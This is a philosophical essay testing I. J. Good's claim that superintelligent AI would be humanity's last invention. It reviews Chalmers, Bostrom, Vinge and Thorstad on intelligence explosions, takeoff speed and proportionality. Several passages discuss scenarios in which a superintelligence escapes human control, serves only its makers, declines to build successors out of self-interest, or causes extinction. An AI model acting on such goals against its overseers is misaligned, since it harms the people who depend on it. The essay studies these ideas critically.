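# Superintelligent AI as the last human invention: how to test the claim

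## What the claim says and the six steps it needs

The idea that artificial intelligence could be the last thing people invent goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine much cleverer than any human would also be better than any human at designing machines. It would design even better machines, and people would not need to invent anything else, as long as the machine stayed under control. Philosophers, novelists and computer scientists have since repeated the argument as a promise or a warning.

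What Good called an "ultraintelligent machine" is now usually called a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion, also Good's phrase, is a short period in which recursive self-improvement carries AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats "singularity" as another name for such an explosion. The last-invention claim is that once superintelligence exists, people no longer need to invent anything. Someone can accept this claim without expecting an explosion, or expect an explosion and still reject the claim, for instance because experiments would still need people to carry them out.

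### Good's argument

Good came to the subject from statistics and code-breaking. During the Second World War he worked under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), recounts that the two men talked there about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he consulted for IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 and spent part of that time evaluating the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns.

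The core of the argument appeared in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM. In it, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

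Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to such a machine. Engineers would first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected science to then undergo an "explosive" development, meaning one far faster than ever before. Medicine would advance rapidly from month to month, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

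The famous version of the claim grew out of two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in January 1963. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reprints Good's note on the text, which dates the first draft to April 1963 and the amended one to May 1964. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects that sentence with the Cold War and writes that Good saw people facing an arms race, pollution and war, and believed that only better thinking could save them. Good also wrote that the machines would create social problems, but that they might solve these along with the ones "created by microbes and men".

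Most of the paper is about the brain. Good wanted to make it less mysterious with a theory of how groups of neurons could carry meaning, which he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess about later ones because ultraintelligent machines would design them. The last-invention argument appears in the section on the value of such machines, which takes up about four of the paper's more than fifty pages.

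Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good argues that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that carried machines well beyond the human level. He concludes that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is "docile enough" to explain how people can control it.

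Barrat observes that Good's condition relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than assuming they would already know. But a machine that gives its makers an honest and complete account of how to restrain it is already cooperating with them. Anyone who relies on the condition has therefore already assumed a good part of the control in question.

Those who quote Good often drop the condition about docility. Barrat complains that it is almost always left out, along with the opening sentence about survival. A collection of quotations, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, ends the sentence at "make". Good also left the condition out when he judged in his conclusions that, more probably than not, an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century and would be the last invention that people need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence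 explosion'". The explosion is the only reason he gives there.

Good also answered an economic objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could also, "at double the cost", build an ultraintelligent one. He cited Bowden as an example of how highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

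The factor of two looks like a hunch, though the 1962 chapter contains some of the reasoning that may lie behind it. Good asked in a note to that chapter why people are not cleverer than they are. One possibility was that a brain above a certain size runs into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. He preferred the explanation that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads as large as they can be without making the body top-heavy. If biological constraints like these hold human intelligence at its present level, they need not apply to machines. A machine builder who reaches that level would then have no particular reason to stop there, and the next improvements might take little extra effort. The comparison of an ordinary baby with a baby Newton gives this some support within the human range, since the two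 brains take about the same resources to grow, but it is much weaker evidence about intelligence greater than Newton's.

### How later writers changed the phrase

Good's forecasts of the date were wrong, but other writers took up his argument and changed its tone. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* is a January 1983 piece in *Omni* by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Looking back in 2001, he explained that he expected the result to be unknowable because the creative impetus "would not be from us".

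Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument, including its condition, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that the machine Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared, and he listed physical extinction among the possibilities. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

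The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more cautiously in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: "Superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make." He reasoned that a superintelligence would be much better than any human at scientific research and technological development, "and possibly better even than all humans taken together". He leaves the machine's loyalty out of this sentence but discusses it in much of the rest of the paper, where he considers what motives designers ought to give such a system. Bostrom also described the change as "a handing over of the baton" in a conversation with the businessman Vikas Shah, *Nick Bostrom — It's the ultimate invention*.

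By the time Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, the phrase had come to describe a threat. Barrat also reported that Good himself had come to a similar view by 1998. Small changes in wording had contributed to the shift. A University of Cambridge article, excerpted in the Afflictor blog post *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make*, has Good predicting the last invention that mankind "will ever make", but Good wrote "need ever make". The Rough Type essay *The last invention* notes the same shift from deliverance to demise, and suggests that it may tell us more about people's loss of confidence than about computers.

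People still use Good's argument. In October 2026, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) restated it in one sentence in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, again without the condition, and then gave his reasons for doubting it. That same month, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI system.

### Three meanings of "last"

These writers use the same phrase for three different predictions. Good's is that people will not need to invent. On this reading, machines can supply everything people want from new technology, including cures, cheaper energy and longer lives. People who enjoy inventing could continue, much as people grow vegetables they could more easily buy. People could also still decide what the machines work on. In his 1962 chapter, Good imagined a single "oracle" controlled by the United Nations, and robots that would take orders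 from people.

Vinge predicted instead that people would no longer direct invention. Directing invention means choosing the problems, judging the results and deciding what to put to use, which people could still do after they stopped solving the problems themselves. Vinge thought they would lose this role because they could not confine or even understand minds so far above their own. They might also give it away. Bostrom suggested that people unsure of their own values could ask a superintelligence to estimate what they would have concluded after thinking for a very long time. People who did this would be delegating part of the choice of goals as well as the choice of means. Whether they would be losing control or using it sensibly depends on how far they could still check the answer and refuse it.

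In his subtitle, Barrat predicts that people may no longer exist. Any invention that kills everyone, including a sufficiently destructive weapon, is trivially the last human invention, so this prediction implies nothing about how good the machine would be at inventing in general.

Good's word "need" and his condition about control each distinguish his prediction from the other two. Looser quotations leave out both, so the sentence fits all three predictions equally well. A reader may then count evidence that machines are becoming very capable in favour of "the last invention" without noticing that the evidence doesn't show whether people will be well served, sidelined or dead.

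### The six steps

To get from a clever machine to the conclusion that people need not invent, the argument has to establish six things.

1. Arrival: people can build a machine that far surpasses them in intellectual work.
2. Self-application: that machine can design machines better than itself.
3. Compounding: the gains from one round of design to the next do not shrink too fast.
4. Transfer: the machine excels at all other invention too, and not only at the design of machines.
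5. Redundancy: people add nothing that is needed, even as the machine's partners.
6. Control: the machine's inventions serve people.

Good gave a probability and a date for the arrival step, but he did not regard it as certain. His 1962 chapter allows for a "ceiling" on machine intelligence. Computers below it would be fantastically useful for retrieving information and would write uninspired music and poetry. In that case, he thought, the main hope for an explosion in the sciences would lie with specially bred men and women. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. Some engineers still had doubts in 1992. Vinge described a workshop that year at which most participants thought computer hardware would match the brain's within ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe. If the minority was right,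 the hardware of the time might have fallen short of the brain's by a factor of ten billion.

Good derives self-application from his definition, but the definition implies only that the machine *could* design a better one, not that it would. He had noticed this difference in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

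The famous paragraph offers little support for compounding beyond the word "unquestionably". Machines could keep improving without ever getting far beyond the first. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next design adds 5 per cent (measured against the first machine), the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The series never ends, but no machine in it is ever more than 20 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that hold up much better than this, and rounds that take little enough time. Whether the gains would hold up depends on how hard intelligence is to improve, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle.

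The transfer step depends heavily on the definition, because a machine that surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities surpasses them in chemistry and medicine as well as in machine design. Bostrom therefore expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including space travel, the elimination of ageing and disease, and very powerful computers. But an invention usually also requires somebody to run experiments or clinical trials and wait for the results, and outstanding intellect shortens only part of that process.

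The intellectual part is also in doubt. Klainerman argues that present AI systems get better at objectives that people have set for them, and that the great breaks in the history of science did not come from moving faster within an existing framework. Training a system means reducing a loss function, a numerical measure of its errors, and he asks what loss function would lead to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects the opposite. In July 2026 he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. If Klainerman is right about machines, his objection strictly applies to arrival rather than transfer, because a system that cannot form new concepts does not surpass people in all intellectual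 activities and so is not an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. In general, a more demanding definition of the machine makes the later steps follow more easily but makes it harder to show that anyone will build it.

A machine that outperforms every person at a task makes people redundant only if a person working with it could not improve the result. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 chapter, in his own anthology, suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The note is signed "A. Ed.", presumably the associate editor, Alan James Mayne. Vinge had similar practical hopes. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, to see whether the pair would outdo either one, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence might be a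 much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building an artificial intelligence. If superintelligence came that way, it would be hard to say whether "people" had stopped inventing.

For the last-invention claim to hold for humanity, people must control the superintelligence, and its inventions must serve people in general. If it invented for its own purposes, people would still need medicines as much as before, and would also need protection from it. Obedience alone is not enough. Bostrom pointed out that its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or that a well-meant but mistaken goal could produce a "false utopia" in which something essential to human life had gone for good.

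The three predictions draw on these steps to different degrees.

| Step | People need not invent | People no longer direct invention | People no longer exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, at least in dangerous fields |
| Self-application | Adds speed and reach | Makes the machines harder to follow | Makes the machines harder to stop |
| Compounding | Adds speed and reach | Makes the machines harder to follow | Makes the machines harder to stop |
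| Transfer | Necessary for every field | Necessary for most fields | Necessary only for the means of doing harm |
| Redundancy | Necessary | Necessary in large part, since people whose help is essential keep some say | Not necessary, though a machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them |
| Control | Must hold | Fails, or people give it up | Must fail |

The two predictions conflict in the bottom row, because Good's conclusion requires control to hold and extinction requires it to fail. Nearly everything above that row supports both predictions. Someone who becomes more confident in the first five steps should therefore expect superintelligence to have larger consequences, but has learned almost nothing about whether those consequences will be good.

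The table also shows that Good's prediction requires a machine with no important gaps in its abilities, since people would otherwise still need to invent some things themselves. Extinction requires less, because it could follow from a machine that was brilliant at biology and useless at architecture.

### Two gaps in the wording

Good compared his machine with individual people ("any man however clever"). A machine could surpass every living scientist individually and still fall well short of what scientists achieve together through specialisation, mutual criticism and numbers. As an invented example, suppose a field employs ten thousand equally good researchers, the machine does the work of ten of them, and everyone's efforts simply add up. The machine would meet Good's definition but contribute only about a thousandth of the total, so progress in the field would nearly stop if the other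 researchers stopped working.

Bostrom's definition also allows a system to qualify as superintelligent without being a match for the scientific community. He compared a superintelligence with "the best human brains" and said that the scientific community does not count as a superintelligence, partly because it is not integrated enough to be a single intellect. He seems to have seen the difficulty, since he was confident that a superintelligence would outdo any human at research but said only "possibly" about all humans together.

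The gap affects self-application as well as redundancy. Large teams design advanced machines, with the help of many other people who make the components and tools. A machine that far surpassed each member of such a team at design could presumably improve on one person's work, but it would not necessarily be better than the whole team. The first ultraintelligent machine might therefore study its own construction and find little that it could improve alone.

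Good's 1962 chapter contains the basis for a reply. He expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, an advantage over human committees, which depend on slow speech. It would then be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Bostrom added that artificial minds are software, so once the first exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. On the invented figures above, a thousand copies would match the whole field. The proper comparison is therefore between all the researchers and all the machines that people can afford to run.

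Copying also shows the other gap. Good based his conclusion on the explosion, but the conclusion doesn't need it. If a machine were better than any human at every kind of invention, and copies of it were cheap, people could run enough copies to outdo all human researchers in every field, even if nobody, including the machine, ever managed to improve it. Provided that human partners added nothing and the machines stayed under control, people would then have no need to invent anything, even though self-application had failed and compounding had never begun. Bostrom's list of the unusual features of superintelligence also separates the last-invention claim from the explosion. He drew the claim from the machine's superiority at research, and only afterwards, as a separate item, wrote that superintelligence would lead to more advanced superintelligence.

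If self-improvement stalled, change would be slower and perhaps less strange, but people could still stop inventing. Someone who proves that an intelligence explosion will happen still needs to argue for transfer, because the gains might stay confined to machine design, and for redundancy and control.

Self-application and compounding do add speed and reach. Better designers finish sooner, and they may also conceive of things that lesser minds cannot. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-quality mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks better. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight, and thought it would not unless someone also rewired it. A million copies of one fixed mind may likewise share its blind spots, and if some useful technologies lie beyond what that kind of mind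 can conceive, all the copies will miss them. People would presumably miss them too, so they would still have no need to invent, but the resulting world would be much more modest than the one Good and Vinge had in mind. Self-improvement may also be how the machine becomes superintelligent in the first place, if people can build only something near their own level.

The version of the claim without an explosion depends heavily on price. According to the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a machine that can do a task as well as a human at any price has very different immediate social implications from one that can do it at the price of a human. Bowden was right to object that a machine won't replace people if it costs more than they do. Good's "double the cost" was a guess about building one machine, but whether people become redundant depends on the cost of running many. Bostrom's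 estimate of nearly nothing per copy leaves out the hardware, and every copy needs hardware and power for as long as it works. While these are scarce, it can make sense to reserve the machines for the problems on which they are furthest ahead and leave the rest to people, even if the machines would do the rest better too. People would then still be inventing things that somebody needed after superintelligence existed.

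## Testing whether smarter machines keep designing smarter ones

Good offered almost no support for the claim that smarter machines would keep designing smarter ones, so later philosophers had to build the argument. Chalmers (2010) asked how a gain in intelligence affects the ability to design intelligent systems. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how much effort each further gain would require. Thorstad (2024) examined both arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and found that neither supports the predicted growth.

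### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades after that.

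Chalmers's main argument that AI will arrive is based on the brain. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to produce it faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, he gave this second argument a lesser role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They argued that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and that anyone who wonders how rarely must live where it did evolve. The existence of humans is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

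Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that is itself easy to improve. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original, although people might run it faster or modify it. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because people who have a working program or learning algorithm can usually make a better one soon afterwards. The method only has to extend from the human level to just above it.

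Most of the difficulty lies in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some fixed margin. If every machine in the line can make a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, then enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. He bases this condition on the proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

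Suppose people can design a machine 1.1 times as intelligent as themselves. The proportionality thesis implies that this machine can design one at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, and so on. The forty-ninth machine would then be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began the series. But proportionality is not enough. If every designer could only make a machine 0.9 times as intelligent as itself, design ability would still be exactly proportional to intelligence, but each generation would be less intelligent than the last. Chalmers's argument therefore also requires people to be at a takeoff point, where they can make something better than themselves. He thinks they probably are, at least in abilities such as programming.

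Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of machines over a limited number of generations, and he suggests a hundred. He also doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. He can use any capacity for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Programming skill might qualify. In this version, other abilities explode only if they are correlated with the self-amplifying one, which Chalmers remarks is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

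The conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, or a decision to stop. AI+ systems might decline to make successors because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would be against their interests. Chalmers thinks missing or contrary motives are the most likely defeaters. His definition excludes the possibility that intelligence is too hard to improve, in which case the argument itself would fail.

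### One comparison with Turing

Chalmers gives only brief evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next gain much larger than 10 per cent. As an illustration, he compares Alan Turing with an average human. He says that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average human would have designed nothing important.

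Thorstad objects that this samples only one moment in the history of computing, and a favourable one. Early researchers in a field can make the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that a little extra ability made a large difference in Turing's time and still doubt that it will keep doing so through a long series of redesigns. Chalmers's restriction to a limited number of generations helps him only a little, because a hundredfold gain in steps of 10 per cent takes 49 generations and the Turing comparison covers at most one.

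Thorstad's other objection is that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. Turing had the mathematics and engineering of his day to work with, so some of the gap between him and an inventor of an earlier century would be in techne, and greater intelligence alone would not close it.

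Chalmers allows his readers to replace "intelligence" with another capacity, so he could restate the example in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad replies that this would weaken the example, because it would then have to show that a small difference in the designers' ability produced a large difference in the design ability of what they made. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It is also not obvious that the difference between the designers was small, since the best evidence of Turing's design ability is what he designed. I think both replies succeed against the example, but they do not show that proportionality is false.

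Long before Thorstad's paper, the AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a related worry about Chalmers's argument, pointing out that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions rule this out, because each machine must exceed its maker by at least the fixed margin. The argument's logic then holds, but the dispute becomes whether real machines could keep to that margin. Chalmers granted this, and said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his case might largely depend on it.

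Chalmers is optimistic partly because he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the best possible design for a mind. Designers are also not limited to small changes, since they can identify a promising design that is very different from the current one and move straight to it. If better designs ran out anyway, speed might make up for much of the loss. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and judges it at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Vinge's doubt about the dog mind run at high speed applies here, because a very fast mind can still be incapable of certain thoughts. Even if better minds are possible, each improvement might be harder to reach than the last.

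At a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This is Good's wording with the nouns changed, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the brain's capacity eventually limits what teaching can achieve. Machine designers can at least change the hardware. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at no more than about 200 times a second, some ten million times slower than a modern processor's clock, and that builders can enlarge a computer far more freely than a brain can grow inside a skull. The parody therefore does not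 refute Good, but anyone who rejects it while accepting his argument is relying on facts about machines that his argument leaves out.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom starts from the moment when a machine roughly matches a human adult in general intellectual ability, and asks how long it would then take to become vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls this a slow takeoff if it lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one if it lasts months or years, and a fast one if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He considers a slow takeoff improbable. His analysis begins with a formula:

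rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, or how much effort it takes to add a further unit of intelligence. Bostrom says that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities. It is also close to a definition, because he would calculate a system's recalcitrance from the effort people put in and the improvement that results, so no observation could contradict it. The substance of his case is how he expects each quantity to change.

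Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise because a promising project attracts more people and money, and because the system eventually passes a "crossover", after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system smarter, could rise or fall. Researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, which leaves harder ones, but some improvements make others easier. Bostrom compares this with a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. He finds high recalcitrance in methods that improve human brains. Better diet does little for people who already eat well, and genetic changes have to wait for children to grow up. He expects recalcitrance to be low for machines near the human level.

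Thorstad discusses five reasons Bostrom gives for this. Once engineers had emulated one brain, they could quickly simplify the emulation or emulate other people. They could give a system far more to read, such as the whole Library of Congress. They could run it on more or better hardware. One clever insight about software might be all that was missing. Or a system's general reasoning might become good enough for the system to apply it to its own design.

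Thorstad finds the proposals about emulation, reading and hardware plausible, but he sees no reason to think that the gains would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped people only to a limited extent. He thinks the other two proposals restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen. A participant in the 2014 online discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* similarly argued that unused hardware and unread text offer only one-off gains, and that developers had probably used up both already. The case for a fast takeoff then has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

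*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, collected other readers' doubts about that part too. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that a technology improves faster when it receives more funding, which she used as a rough measure of effort. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit the same wall of growing complexity that human minds face. Bengio presented this as an informed guess, and the opposing evidence was not much firmer.

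### The curve that reaches infinity in 18 months

Bostrom also worked through a numerical model. As Thorstad describes it, the system needs 7.5 months to double its intelligence and 17.9 months to multiply it by a thousand, and the curve goes to infinity after a year and a half.

The model assumes that the system's contribution to its own improvement grows in proportion to its intelligence. It also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Let I stand for intelligence and c for the effort that people contribute, which stays constant. Optimisation power is then c + I and recalcitrance is 1/I, which gives

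dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = I(c + I).

The clock starts when the system contributes as much as people do, so that I = c. Before the system contributed anything, the equation was dI/dt = cI, which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom takes the doubling time in that earlier period to be 18 months, and this fixes c at ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. The solution, with t in months, is

I ÷ (c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18).

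At 18 months the right-hand side equals 1, which no finite value of I can satisfy. The equation reproduces Thorstad's figures, but only the first doubling takes 7.5 months. The next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. If every doubling took 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase would take more than six years. In this model it takes 17.97 months, slightly longer than the reported 17.9. The asymptote is at 18 months because it always comes one old doubling time after the clock starts. An earlier doubling time of three years would have put it at three years.

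The result depends almost entirely on the falling recalcitrance. The cases in the table below start from the same point, with the same human effort and the same contribution from the machine, and differ only in how recalcitrance changes afterwards.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's model) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
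| stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15.4 months | over 2,000 years |

The first doublings differ by a factor of about two, which would be hard to detect with a rough measure of intelligence and uncertain effort figures, but the long-run results differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Thorstad therefore concentrates on Bostrom's reason for assuming that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom supposes that capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, a rate he says roughly matches Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. If effort stays constant and each doubling takes the same time, the system must be getting easier to improve. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Thorstad cites an economic estimate that semiconductor research became about eighteen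 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept the doublings coming by spending far more on it. He also denies that twice the hardware means twice the intelligence. He argues that, with both corrections, the same history points to rising recalcitrance, and Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

Bostrom wrote "suppose", so one can read the passage as an illustration of how an explosion might go. On that reading he didn't get history wrong, but the 18-month curve is no evidence that an explosion will happen.

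### How much evidence the claim needs

Thorstad thinks that defenders of an intelligence explosion carry the burden of proof. The singularity hypothesis, as he calls it, predicts that growth will accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers such a claim improbable even before looking at the details, and thinks a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible. He also gives several general reasons to expect a slowdown, including that good ideas become harder to find, one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and resources and physical laws set limits. Bostrom concedes that nothing as large and quick as a fast or moderate takeoff has ever happened, so its base rate is zero.

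World population shows why Thorstad insists on the word "sustained". It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it fitted an exponential curve well, or even a hyperbolic one, which, like Bostrom's, goes to infinity at a finite date. A well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who checked the hyperbolic model against the data of the early 1960s would have found a good fit and wrongly concluded that the growth would continue on that curve.

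Some versions of the claim carry a lighter burden, though. If each generation of machines took a year and was 10 per cent better than the last, machines would reach a hundred times the human level in 49 years. This steady exponential growth is far slower than Bostrom's curve, but it would still fit Chalmers's loose timetable of decades. Chalmers also thinks that opponents should explain exactly where the process would break down. Thorstad has given an explanation, but his reasons are mostly about research in general and don't show whether the slowdown would come just above the human level or far beyond it.

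Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. His objections therefore do not apply to the version of Good's last-invention claim that relies on cheap copies instead of an intelligence explosion. But if engineers can build only machines near their own level, any further progress would have to come from compounding improvements, and his objections apply in full.

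### Why "linear" depends on the scale

Thorstad's most concrete evidence is a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance rose only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in it would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

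He makes the same point with transistors. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Someone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware would have to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Thorstad finds that implausible. He asks anyone who accepts it to explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why 33 million times as much of it should make computers 33 million times better at designing intelligent systems.

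A straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another, which complicates the test. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) explains this with chess. Elo ratings, which people usually treat as a plain measure of skill, are a logarithm of a quantity called strength, adjusted with constants so that the numbers resemble an older rating system. Strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player with three times an opponent's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

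If a chess program's rating rises by 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its strength is multiplied by about 1.78 each year and grows a thousandfold in twelve years. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as linear or exponential. The transistor figures can also be described either way, since a 33-millionfold increase is about 25 doublings, which can be counted as equal steps.

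This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it. If the computing power behind the imaginary program doubled every year, it would grow about four-thousandfold in those twelve years while strength grew a thousandfold. Strength would grow exponentially over time but still more slowly than computing power. The proportionality thesis is also about the ability to design smarter machines, which neither scale measures, since a program can become a thousand times stronger at chess without becoming any better at designing chess programs.

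The choice of scale is as much of a problem for those who expect an explosion. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions leave the choice of scale largely open. According to Brundage, Bostrom follows the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in suggesting that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. On that scale, Turing and an average human are close together, as Chalmers's example requires, but they would be far apart on a scale based on what each had designed.

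A more basic difficulty is that researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Ord contrasts the usual practice of testing AI systems on many kinds of task with the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A system that had absorbed huge amounts of data could score well on the tasks but badly on Chollet's test. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show whether one gap was twice as large as another, which researchers would need to know to test a thesis about proportionate gains.

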